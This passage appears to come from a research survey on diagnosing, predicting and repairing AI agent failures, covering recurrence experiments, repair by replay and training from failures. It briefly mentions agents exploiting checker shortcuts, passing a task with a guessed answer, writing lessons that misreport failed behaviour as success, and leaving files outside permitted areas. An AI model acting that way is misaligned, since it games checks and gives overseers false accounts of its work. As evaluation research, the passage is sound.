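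The label also partly restates the outcome, because a group that keeps a flawed interpretation until the end will usually give a wrong answer. To make the label useful for forecasting, researchers would need a trigger that they can find in a question before the debate starts, such as a term with two plausible meanings. For example, "third-quarter sales" is ambiguous at a company whose financial year starts in April. Researchers could then forecast failure on every question that contains such a term, whether or not any agent goes on to misread it.

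## What recurrence experiments have found

Huang and colleagues used their ProbeAgent system to test whether agents repeat their errors on new tasks. They measured how often the explained errors recurred but did not compare reasoning labels with tool or task labels.

### How ProbeAgent tests an explanation

ProbeAgent starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has already failed once. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, builds a variant of one of these tasks, along with a checking program and a reference solution. ProbeAgent uses the variant only if the reference solution passes the check, doing nothing fails it, and a second session of the same model finds no fault in the instructions or the checker. The most common fault, found in 565 of 1,451 rounds of test-building, was a shortcut that the checker would have rewarded.

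When the agent fails one of these variants, the model explains the failure in four parts. For the sales run, they might look like this:

| Part of the explanation | Sales run |
|---|---|
| What the agent did wrong or left out | Treated 1,000 rows as every order |
| Point in the task | After the query and before the sum |
| Trigger | The tool returns part of the data and states how many records matched |
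| Correction | Fetch the remaining rows before adding them up |

The model then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the domain, data, tools, names or output format. These go through the same checks. One sibling of the sales run might be the support inbox that shows 50 of 600 complaints. Another might ask how many appointments a hospital has, when its booking system returns one page of appointments at a time along with the full count.

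ProbeAgent queues three siblings for each new type of failure and runs the agent three times on each. A language model compares each run with the original explanation and judges whether the same error occurred. If the agent fetched all 600 complaints but miscounted them, the run would not count as a recurrence because the error would be different.

If yⱼ is 1 when the judge finds the error in at least one attempt at sibling j, and 0 otherwise, then for m siblings the number with a recurrence is

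ρ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ.

The verdict depends on m and the share ρ/m. Huang and colleagues tested 119 of their 239 explanations on siblings before the search budget ran out.

| Verdict | Rule | Explanations | Share of the 94 with enough siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent behavior | m ≥ 3 and ρ/m ≥ 2/3 | 20 | 21% |
| Weak | m ≥ 3 and ρ/m above 0 but below 2/3 | 26 | 28% |
| Task-specific | m ≥ 3 and ρ = 0 | 48 | 51% |
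| Unverified | m < 3 | 25 | – |

### What the 21% means

Half of the adequately tested errors never recurred, even on tasks the builder designed to provoke them. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that is based on a single failed trace, however convincing the explanation.

This does not mean that half of the explanations were wrong. A sibling may have lacked the real trigger, perhaps because the builder changed a detail that mattered. The agent may also make the error only occasionally and have avoided it by chance.

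The rule also makes some errors look more regular than they are, because one occurrence in three attempts is enough for a sibling to count. If an agent makes an error with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in three independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)³.

An agent that makes the error 20% of the time will therefore show it in 49% of siblings. With three siblings, the error has a 48% chance of meeting the criterion for agent behavior and a 13% chance of being classed as task-specific. Two rounds of testing can easily give opposite verdicts on the same habit.

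A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with tasks without the trigger. Suppose an agent forgets to save its output in a fifth of all jobs, whatever they involve. ProbeAgent would correctly classify this failure as agent behavior about half the time, but the trigger in its explanation would not help a developer predict which jobs are at risk. Testing the agent on pairs of tasks that differ only in the trigger would show whether the trigger matters.

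The 21% also does not estimate how often errors recur in ordinary work, because the builder made the sibling tasks to reproduce one particular agent's failure. For this reason, Huang and colleagues leave the siblings out when they compare agents' failure rates.

Language models perform nearly every step. GPT-5.6 Sol builds the tasks, reviews them and explains the failures, and it is also one of the models under test. People checked the descriptions of groups of failures, but the researchers report no similar check of the recurrence judgments. In a manual audit of 20 environments, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. Such flaws could cause an agent to fail several siblings, although the judge is supposed to ignore failures that do not match the explanation.

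The starting tasks came from ten benchmarks, but five tasks produced about 94% of the groups of failures in a breakdown of 16 of the 22 combinations of model and harness. These five were a banking-support conversation, two data-pipeline jobs and two general research questions. Software repair is barely represented. Of 12 candidate tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, the agent solved six and the builder could not construct the other six.

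Huang and colleagues give four examples of the failures they found, and not all of them are reasoning errors. In one, an agent treats handing a customer over to a human as the end of the job and omits the closing steps that the instructions require. This is close to a reasoning error, because the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished. The other three describe behavior or outcomes: an agent keeps planning a call without making it, researches until the run ends and never creates the file, or leaves a stray file outside the permitted area. The published counts do not separate these kinds of error, so they cannot show whether reasoning errors recur more often than the rest.

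### One category, 163 groups

ProbeAgent also groups failures by cause. It converts the explanation of each failure into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that failures with similar explanations end up close together. It links very similar pairs automatically and uses a language model to decide the doubtful ones. It then breaks up any group whose members are not clearly more similar to each other than to failures outside it.

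The researchers also sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories. The largest, "incomplete", contained 264 failures, which belonged to 163 of ProbeAgent's groups. Some of these agents planned the work but never began it, while others did the work but stopped before delivering the file.

The number of groups depends heavily on the settings. Without the step that breaks up loose groups, the 961 failures formed 23 groups instead of 505, and one group contained 650 of the failures. A much stricter setting produced 665 groups, only 38 of which had more than one member. The 163 groups are therefore evidence that "incomplete" covers many different errors, but not that there are 163 distinct ones.

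Most groups are too small for forecasting. In the full collection of 1,244 failures, 361 of the 565 groups have a single member. Only 33 groups count as agent behavior once the sibling results for their members are combined, and 404 have no sibling test.

Two annotators generally agreed with the descriptions of the groups. Each read 30 failures and saw every failure twice, once with the description of its own group and once with a similar description from another group. On average they accepted 90.0% of the right descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the wrong ones. This shows that the descriptions fit past failures, but it doesn't show whether they predict new ones.

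### Do errors survive a change of model or harness?

If a model causes an error, the error should often reappear when that model runs in another harness. Huang and colleagues examined nine pairs of closely related agents. Three pairs were GPT-5.6 variants in the same harness, and the other six each paired Claude Sonnet 5 in one harness with the same model in another. Four of the nine pairs (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%).

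This is consistent with some errors persisting across a change of model or harness, but the evidence is weak. If two fewer related pairs had shared a group, their rate would have been 22%. The researchers also gave the related agents the same four starting tasks. Unrelated agents may have had fewer starting tasks in common, and so fewer chances to fail in the same way.

Two of the three model pairs shared a group, but only two of the six harness pairs did, even though both members of each harness pair used the same model. One harness, Terminus 2, ran out of time on 46% of its runs with Sonnet 5, compared with 12% to 13% for the other three. When the researchers counted only completed runs, one of the two harness pairs that had shared a group no longer did. Because most harness pairs shared no group, developers should be careful about reusing a list of known errors with a new harness.

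### Why another study reports 81%

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure nearly four times as high. The paper is about an AI tutor for Vietnamese schools, but its data on repeated failures come from Formula, a financial-reasoning benchmark. The agent keeps a "playbook" of written lessons from earlier tasks, which is added to its instructions. It failed 142 times over 500 tasks. Of those failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73 resembled at least five.

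To measure how similar two failures were, the researchers converted a written description of each error and its suspected root cause into an embedding. They counted the failures as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

| | ProbeAgent | DeepEdu-F |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 20 of 94 explanations (21%) | 115 of 142 failures (81%) |
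| New tasks | Siblings that keep the trigger and change the context | Later tasks from the same benchmark |
| What counts as a match | A judge finds the same error in the new run | The two descriptions have similar wording or meaning |
| How many matches are needed | At least two-thirds of the siblings | One later failure |
| The agent | Unchanged | Its playbook changes as it works |

Requiring only one match makes a large difference because an early failure in the DeepEdu-F run has more than 100 later failures to match. If each pair of failures had a 4% chance of passing the similarity threshold, about 82% of the failures would match at least one later failure, even with no real pattern behind the matches. However, only about 23% would match five or more, and the actual figure was 51%. The descriptions therefore seem to form clusters, but the 81% on its own is weak evidence of this.

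Similar descriptions may not mean similar errors, because most descriptions from a single benchmark will use the same vocabulary of formulas, rates and rounding. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a different embedding model on 12 failures they had sorted by hand into three types. The average similarity was 0.704 for failures of the same type and 0.656 for failures of different types. The types separated clearly only after they subtracted the average embedding from each failure's embedding. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe such a correction.

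The changing playbook could have affected the result in either direction. It may have prevented some repeats, but a playbook can also cause failures. In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, an agent that could add lessons but never remove them built up 919 entries, and its accuracy fell from a peak of about 57% to about 7%. By the end, it often failed to give a usable answer.

The analysis also leaves out the 358 tasks that the agent solved, many of which may have presented the same difficulties. The DeepEdu-F figure still suggests that an agent working through one type of task will often meet a failure whose description resembles an earlier one, so a record of past diagnoses may be worth keeping.

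### Does the stage of a task predict failure?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, directly tested whether one type of label carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They had eight coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, control simulated robots. The agents attempted 456 hard tasks from a collection of 35 suites, each a set of related tasks in one simulator.

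The researchers used other agents to divide 427 of the tasks into stages. For example, a robot that has to store a tomato in a fridge must first open the door, then place the tomato on a shelf or in a drawer, and finally shut the door, which makes three stages. Each stage has a type, such as "open", "put in" or "insert". For each failed attempt, the labeling agent marked the stage where an irreversible event, such as a fall, occurred. If there was no such event, it marked the stage with the earliest mistake that the robot's controller never corrected. The failure rate of a stage type is the number of times attempts failed there, divided by the number of times they reached it.

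Wang and colleagues then left out one suite at a time, ranked pairs of stage types by their failure rates in the other suites, and checked whether the same type was harder in the suite they had left out. The ranking held for 55% of 313 pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Knowing that inserting a part is harder than closing a lid in most suites therefore barely helps predict which will be harder in a new one. Rankings of nine broader categories held somewhat more often, for 66% of 76 pairs.

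Stage types looked more useful in another test, where the new tasks came from familiar suites. The researchers forecast whether an attempt would fail at a stage it had reached, and scored the forecasts by log loss. If a forecast gave probability p to what actually happened, its penalty is −ln p, so confident mistakes cost the most. The starting point was a forecast that knew only how much access the agent had to the simulator. Adding one more fact reduced the loss by these amounts:

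| Added information | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| Which agent made the attempt | 13% |
| Stage type | 7.4% |
| Stage category | 5.6% |
| Suite | 3.9% |
| Type of robot body | 2.8% |

Of these facts, which agent is running is the most useful for forecasting. But a developer with only one agent cannot use it to tell risky tasks from safe ones, because it is the same for every task. For that developer, the stage type is the best predictor in the table, as long as the new tasks come from a familiar suite. Someone who tests a taxonomy only on new tasks from familiar suites could easily conclude that it generalizes when it does not.

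### The same stage, but different errors

Different agents often failed the same task at the same stage. Among the three strongest agents, 56% of pairs of failed attempts at the same test broke down at the same stage, compared with 31% expected by chance. These tests used the Standard Setting, where the agent sees only the robot's sensors. A task's most common point of failure also tended to stay the same when the agents could read the full state of the simulator and reset it at will. Where other agents failed on a task is therefore a reasonable guide to where the next one will fail on it.

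Agents that fail at the same stage of a task often fail in different ways. When two agents failed at the same stage in the Standard Setting, their labels shared a visible problem in only 40% of cases. In one task, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup, pour it through a slot and catch it again after it bounced off a ramp. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch and failed at the second. Four of them touched the slot or the ramp with the cup, which the rules forbid. Another held the cup too high, and the other two never got the ball out of the cup. A taxonomy based on stages would treat these seven failures as one type, although they need at least three different fixes.

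The study cannot show whether reasoning labels would have predicted failures better. The labels came from videos and logs, which often do not show whether the agent misjudged where an object was or moved the robot badly. For 47% of the failures, the labeling agents gave no root cause more specific than "control".

Many of these failures also have no close equivalent in office work or software. About 68% involved a control problem, such as an unsuitable grasp or a poorly planned movement, and 12% involved what the researchers call cognition, which includes planning and perception. A failure could involve both. Opening a jar depends more on the robot's hand than opening a file depends on the computer, so stage rankings might transfer better between two sets of office tasks than between two robot suites. The robot evidence is a reason to test labels on unfamiliar material, but it does not establish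 how well stage labels would work for a sales agent.

*AgentSpec* (2026) hints that some reasoning errors depend less on their setting than others. It examined agents in several simulated environments and found that failures in all of them often involved losing track of what had already happened. In one run, an agent mistook a pillow it had already placed for its next target, then repeatedly picked it up and put it down. Other errors varied more between environments. Two benchmarks mostly exposed problems with recognizing objects, and two others exposed poor adaptation to the rules of the environment. However, "losing track" is a broad category that includes repetitive loops, so finding it in every environment does not show that the same agent makes the same specific error in each.

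### Failures that appear in every domain

Barke and colleagues labeled failed runs in four domains, which allows a similar comparison. The table shows the share of failures for six of their nine categories.

| Root cause | Retail (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Magentic-One (44) | Earlier benchmarks (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
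| Instruction or plan adherence failure | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Invention of new information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Under-specified user intent | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guardrails triggered | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |

Misread tool outputs are common in every domain tested, while requests that lack necessary information account for anywhere from none to a third of the failures. Any agent that uses tools can misread a result, but only some jobs involve customers who may leave out details, such as which lamp they want. The pattern fits the idea that reasoning errors carry over between domains better than problems specific to one kind of task.

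The table supports a claim about misread outputs more than one about reasoning errors in general. Inventing information is also a reasoning error, but its share rises from 2.6% in retail to 17.8% in the earlier benchmarks. The share for misunderstanding the user's goal ranges from 0% to 15.4%. Even for misread outputs, the sample is small. The 20.5% in retail is eight runs out of 39, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 36%.

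How often an error makes an agent fail depends on the agent's overall failure rate as well as the error's share of failures. The retail agent, which used GPT-4o, failed 39 of 115 tasks, and misreading a tool's output was the root cause of failure in about 7% of all 115 attempts. There is no comparable figure for Magentic-One because Barke and colleagues sampled only failed runs.

The four columns also come from different agents, but a fair test of recurrence would follow one agent through all four domains. The table can still show that developers who move into a new domain should expect some misreadings, whichever agent they use.

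Claims that failures "recur" across benchmarks often have this weaker meaning. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop; unrelated to a training method with the same name) analyzed about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks. It sorts failures into problems with actions and plans, monitoring progress, and judging the outcome, and reports that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. It attributes these patterns to missing skills such as keeping track of the current state. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reaches a similar view from 27 earlier papers, which document recurring failure modes in otherwise unrelated evaluations.

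Both findings suggest that a common set of categories is possible. But an error can recur across benchmarks without any agent repeating it, for example if half of all agents misread partial results on one benchmark and the other half do so on another.

### Arithmetic errors that come and go

Education researchers met the same problem decades ago, when they tried to explain pupils' mistakes in subtraction. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn recounts how John Seely Brown and Richard Burton found in 1978 that pupils had a surprisingly large variety of "bugs", small misconceptions that lead to systematic errors. For example, a pupil may always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger one, and so get 26 for 52 − 38 instead of 14.

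A diagnosis like this allows unusually precise predictions. A teacher who knows the pupil's bug can predict that the pupil will answer 34 to 71 − 45, not just that the answer will be wrong. Few labels for agent failures are specific enough for this kind of prediction.

Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that computer programs for identifying subtraction errors could not diagnose about half of the children they analyzed.

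One difficulty is that pupils do not keep the same bug. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn as writing in 1990 that they "shift back and forth among bugs", which he called bug migration. On his account, the pupil has a stable but incomplete procedure, so they get stuck at the same kind of point each time but improvise different ways out. A pupil who has never learned to borrow across a zero will get stuck on 305 − 128, where the right answer is 177. One day they might subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and write 223. The next day they might put a zero wherever the top digit is too small and write 200.

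An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so its errors could look much like bug migration in children, though the causes are probably different. Given only 1,000 of 4,212 orders, the sales agent might treat them as complete in one run, estimate the missing sales from the average order in another, and give up in a third.

ProbeAgent's judge looks for the original error, so it would count only the first of these as a recurrence. If the agent mostly responded in the other two ways, ProbeAgent could call the error task-specific even though the agent had failed every time it received a partial result. For some agents, it may be easier to predict which situations cause trouble than which mistakes they will make. Researchers could catch such cases by also recording how often the agent fails the sibling in any way, and comparing that rate with its failure rate on matching tasks without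 the trigger.

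## Using a diagnosis to repair a failed run

An error that rarely recurs may still be worth diagnosing if the diagnosis helps repair the run in which it happened. In the sales run, a developer could return the agent to step 4, point out that it has only 1,000 of the 4,212 orders, and let it continue. If the new report gives the true total of $8.7 million, the correction may have worked, or the agent might have noticed the missing rows on a second attempt without it.

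### Telling a repair from a lucky retry

Retries alone can make a useless correction look good. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in three more attempts. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, therefore credit a correction only with the success it adds. They return the agent to a step in the failed run and replace its original action a with a new action a′. If h is the history before that step, and p(h, a) is the chance that the agent goes on to succeed after action a, then

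net gain = p(h, a′) − p(h, a).

Suppose the sales agent succeeds in 70% of continuations with the correction and 30% without it. The correction's net gain is then 40 percentage points.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured this gain for 62 failed runs in an online retailer's simulated back office, where agents issue refunds, handle recalls and record damaged stock. A language model read each failed run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action, as a placebo.

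The researchers had picked failures that seemed stable, on tasks where the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts. Even so, when they restarted the runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo for comparison, a method that had no effect would appear to repair more than a quarter of failures.

The chance of a lucky recovery also depends on where the agent restarts, so a fair comparison has to restart from the same step. At the steps chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, the agents succeeded in 55.8% of continuations with the replacement action and about 4.5% with the original.

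In one run, an agent paid a customer for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five continuations from each rewrite succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded when the original refund stayed in place. Five continuations are too few for a precise estimate, but a diagnosis one step away from a good one can apparently make the outcome worse.

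### How SymTrace replays a run

Luan and colleagues built a system called SymTrace to hold the early part of a run fixed while changing what follows. They tested it on the 536 failures in their SymFail collection, which come from three multi-agent systems: AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. SymTrace works as follows:

1. During the original run, it records every request to the model or a tool, along with the reply.
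2. For a replay, it restarts the multi-agent system. Whenever an agent makes a request, SymTrace checks that it matches the record and returns the recorded reply.
3. If a request does not match, the replay stops.
4. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds a correction to the model's input. From then on, the model and tools respond live.

Replaying a recorded reply does not repeat the action's effect on the outside world. If an agent had changed a record on a website, the replay would return the old success message without changing the record again. Of the 200 tasks, 70 required such changes, and the researchers kept failures that might depend on them.

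Before testing any corrections, Luan and colleagues measured how often the original failure recurred. It recurred in 67.97% of full reruns and 80.78% of replays from the step that human annotators had marked. Replaying raised the rate less when the marked step came early and left few recorded events to reuse. In the 71% of cases with only two or three such events, the rate rose by 9.8 percentage points. With at least nine events, it rose by 25.7 points.

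Successful runs were unstable too. The researchers reran 54 of them three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

A retry can also pass without fixing the original error. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but it never obtained the weather records. In a full rerun, it again failed to obtain them, but it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, and the answer passed.

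### One correction against three retries

Luan and colleagues then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Generic correction at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Generic correction at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with a standard critique | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after the agents reflect on their old answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
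| Plain full rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Specific correction at the suspected step | 1 | 20.15% |

SymTrace finds the suspected step by checking each finished step against simple rules for signs of trouble, such as a repeated action or an unresolved error. A language model then confirms or rejects the categories the rules suggest. SymTrace intervenes at the first step whose score passes a threshold. Neither the rules nor the model has access to the correct answer.

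The single correction repaired more failures than three plain reruns in every system, with 25.0% against 3.8% in CrewAI and about twice as many in the other two. It did not fix 23 of the 37 failures that plain reruns repaired, so its advantage did not come simply from repairing the easy cases.

However, the full reruns may have been unusually weak. Their prompt told the agents to "return only the final answer" and a note on what evidence they would need, which could have discouraged them from looking for that evidence. The standard critique also used the same text for every failure, so it could not point to a particular mistake.

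The published count of requests to the model is also lower than expected for plain reruns. They left 499 failures unrepaired. With three attempts each, those failures alone should have taken 1,497 attempts, but the paper lists only 1,021 requests for this method. Either the log omits many requests, or many attempts ended before they reached the model. The single correction used 1,328 requests. If the counts are right, it repaired about twice as many failures per request as plain reruns.

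The experiment also lacks a placebo correction at the suspected step. The replays from the annotators' steps come close because they restarted runs without a correction. However, Luan and colleagues report only how often the same failure returned, so the other 19% of those replays could have ended in different failures or in success.

Luan and colleagues tested the corrections only on failed runs, but a live system would also interrupt runs that were going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes a batch of question-answering runs in which interventions rescued seven failures but broke eleven runs that would have succeeded. One agent had correctly answered "Gweilo" when asked for a Cantonese slang term. After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

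### From category to repair instruction

SymTrace pairs each of the four SymFail categories with its own kind of evidence and request.

| Category | Evidence for the agent | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint of the task | The constraint and the action that conflicts with it | An alternative that meets the constraint |
| Repeats steps or stalls | The repeated steps and the unfinished goal | An action that makes progress |
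| Leaves a problem in the environment unresolved | The problem and the signs of it | A solution before the agent continues |
| Acts inconsistently with a plan or outcome | The plan, the action and the outcome | A decision that removes the inconsistency |

The prompt SymTrace sends is less specific than this mapping. It includes the step, the category and the evidence, but its instruction to revise the step is worded the same way every time. For the sales run, the evidence would be the two row counts. An agent that read "1,000 rows returned, 4,212 matched" could probably work out what to do whichever of the four categories it was given.

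The experiment cannot show whether the category helped. Corrections at random and final steps used a generic prompt without a category or evidence, so they differed from corrections at the suspected step in both location and content. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test the parts separately. They could add two conditions at the suspected step, one with the generic prompt and one with the evidence but not the category.

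### AgentDebug's feedback and its baselines

*AgentDebug* also uses its diagnoses to repair failed runs. It finds the step where the failure began and reruns the agent from there with feedback about the error. Its abstract reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, which could mean a rise from 50% to 63% or from 10% to 12.6%. The abstract does not name the repair methods used for comparison or give the number of attempts each one received, so some of the gain could come from retries that succeeded by chance.

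A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. *DoVer*, a 2026 system that edits agents' messages or plans to test explanations of a failure, turned 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes. *DoVer* also found that several interventions could each repair the same failure. In the sales run, for example, correcting either step 4 or step 6 would probably work.

### Step, evidence, category or suggested action?

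*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the location of an error from the content of the diagnosis. The study covers 144 failures by Claude 4.5 Sonnet on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In most conditions, the agent restarted just before the step that human annotators had marked as the root cause. It had one more attempt, and the kind of help it received varied by condition.

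| Help | Restart point | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| History of the failed run only | Human-marked step | 13.9% |
| The agent's own diagnosis | Human-marked step | 15.3% |
| Human diagnosis | Human-marked step | 31.9% |
| Automated diagnosis | Step chosen by the diagnosing model | 28.5% |

Restarting at the right place without a diagnosis repaired 20 runs, and adding a human diagnosis increased this to 46. The content of the diagnosis therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. But each full diagnosis combined a category, evidence and a suggested correction, and the researchers warn that the prompts also differed in format.

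The automated diagnoses led to nearly as many repaired runs as the human ones. Yet the diagnosing system chose the same step and detailed category as the annotators in only 15% to 19% of these runs, depending on the model used. A diagnosis can apparently be useful without matching the annotators' label.

In Canale and Soulis's experiment, the diagnosing model could only replace one action, and the software removed any explanatory text, so the agent received no category or explanation. The best model still achieved a net gain of 51.3 points, which shows that a good action at a well-chosen step can be enough to repair a run.

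The choice of step also mattered. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step but let it choose the action, its gain fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Choosing the same step as other models was a poor predictor of successful repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth at repair.

Some replacement actions made the agent read a document or record it had skipped, with an average gain of 41.1 points. Others directly redid the faulty operation, with an average gain of 46.5 points. Giving an agent the missing evidence may therefore work about as well as correcting its action, although the two kinds of repair were used on different runs.

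Knowing the cause of a failure can also be enough for a capable agent to fix it. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave robot-controlling agents tasks with hidden traps, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise, and then gave them progressively more feedback about their failures. Revealing the hidden cause largely eliminated the errors of the two strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The weaker models had trouble carrying out a solution as well as finding one, so they may need more than an explanation.

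The best repair can even differ between agents that make the same mistake. Liao and Liang tested corrections in ALFWorld, mostly for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 29 of 30 selected failures, the best correction came from a planning program with full knowledge of the household. But how much it helped depended on where they inserted it. The best gains available at three points in the same run differed by 51 percentage points on average.

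They also chose repairs for the small model by testing them on a larger one. In ALFWorld, this scored 25 points lower than testing them on the small model itself. The larger model could sometimes recover without help at a step where the small one needed it. Developers should therefore retest a repair before using it with another model, including a newer version of the same one.

The gains in these studies came from giving the agent specific information about what had gone wrong, or a better action, at a step where it could still use it. None of the experiments changed the category while keeping the step, evidence and suggested action fixed, so they don't show whether the category itself helps. Categories may still help indirectly, since SymTrace uses them to search for evidence.

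To test whether the label helps repair the sales run, researchers could restart the agent at step 4 many times with no help, with the row counts, with the label "misread a tool's output", with both, or with the row counts and a wrong label. If the agent did equally well with the right label, the wrong label and no label, the category would be useful for keeping records but not for repairing the run.

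### Do lessons from failures help on new tasks?

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a correction for one run may be too specific to help with the next. For example, telling the sales agent to fetch the other 3,212 orders would fix the report but would not help with a support inbox.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can draw more general lessons from their failures. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the lessons went into either a memory of past reasoning, a written skill document, or guidance in the harness. The tests covered ten models and included tasks in simulated households, customer service, web navigation and online shopping.

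For each model, the researchers selected tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agents worked through these tasks and learned only from the failed runs, without scores, correct answers or expert solutions. After each update, they made one more attempt at the tasks that had prompted it. The researchers also periodically tested the agents on a separate set of new tasks, without letting them learn during these tests.

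The agents solved some of the tasks they had originally failed but rarely made lasting progress on new ones. On the web-navigation tasks, retries solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of the original failures. Some of these successes were probably luck, since an agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it three times in a row about half the time. On new web tasks, most setups ended with a success rate no higher than the one they started with. In the worst case, the smallest Qwen model fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on a copy of Reddit, though with only 27 test tasks, that is a drop from seven successes to two.

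There were exceptions, such as a larger Qwen model whose average shopping score rose from 21.6% to 32.2% with a skill document. But extending practice in the household experiment to 800 tasks did not lead to sustained gains on new tasks.

Many of the lessons came from bad diagnoses. Three annotators compared lessons with the failed runs they came from and looked for four problems. The table gives the range of percentages for each problem across the 11 combinations of model, method and environment. A lesson could have several problems, so the percentages cannot be added together.

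| Problem | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|
| Treats behavior that contributed to the failure as a success | 19.7%–43.8% |
| Blames the wrong cause or invents one | 24.6%–53.2% |
| Turns a limited observation into too broad or certain a rule | 19.5%–35.1% |
| Gives instructions likely to cause further failures | 23.0%–43.2% |

In one household task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found a statue on the first shelf, left it there to look for the lamp, and ran out of steps. In the lesson it recorded, the agent praised the exhaustive search as a success and advised future agents to finish checking one kind of container before trying another.

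In the three environments where both models used the harness method, the stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the wrong cause less often, in 24.6% to 39.0% of updates compared with 32.4% to 44.2% for the larger Qwen model.

But better diagnosis alone did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues repeated five of the experiments using only lessons that people had verified as correct. Recovery of the original tasks improved modestly in all five, though in four of them the final scores on new tasks were no better than with no lessons. The researchers found that even correct lessons were often tied to specific steps and conditions in the original task.

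For the sales agent, such a lesson would be "the orders table returns only 1,000 rows at a time". A lesson based on the reasoning error would be "compare the number of records received with the number that matched", which could also apply to the inbox. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the two kinds, so their results do not show whether basing lessons on reasoning errors would improve transfer.

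With the larger Qwen model, agents improved more on new tasks when they learned from successful runs than when they learned from failed ones. Telling the agents which runs had failed and why, or letting them investigate a failure further, usually brought smaller gains. A successful run shows a complete procedure that works, while a failed one may show only what to avoid. But the successes came from tasks the model had solved three times in a row, and the failures from tasks it had failed three times, so task difficulty could explain part of the difference. A fairer test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same tasks.

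## Using a diagnosis to choose training data

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, written lessons rarely helped agents with new tasks. Developers can also train the model, which changes its weights. Most of the studies below use reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely.

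Developers can use a failure label in training in three ways. They can select or build practice tasks that exercise the weakness. They can score individual steps, so that a mistake counts against the agent even if the run succeeds. They can also reward or penalize what the agent writes in its reasoning. For the sales agent, that would mean practicing with partial query results, giving a low score to the sum over 1,000 rows, or penalizing its statement that it has every order.

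### From failed runs to practice tasks

In *TRACE: Capability-Targeted Agentic Training*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) generate practice tasks from an agent's own failures. (Their system is unrelated to the TRACE study by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues.) They label capabilities instead of errors. A capability is one or more actions that an agent must take to solve certain tasks, such as finding the right customer record before canceling a flight. The system works as follows:

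1. The agent attempts a set of tasks. A language model compares the successful and failed runs and lists capabilities that might explain the difference.
2. The model goes through every run and marks each capability as present, lacking or not needed.
3. For each capability, TRACE calculates how often the agent lacked it in failed runs and in successful runs, counting only the runs that needed it.
4. TRACE keeps a capability if this error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher in failed runs, and if the agent lacked the capability in at least 10% of all failed runs. It repeats the labeling several times and keeps only the capabilities that pass consistently.
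5. For each remaining capability, a language model writes a program that generates practice tasks. These use the same tools and data formats as the original tasks, and the program checks the results automatically.
6. TRACE trains a separate adapter on each set of practice tasks. An adapter is a set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each one here is about 5% of the model's size.
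7. Finally, TRACE trains a small "gate" that chooses which adapter to use for each token.

The quantity in step 4 is

gap = (lacking in failed runs / failed runs that needed it) − (lacking in successful runs / successful runs that needed it).

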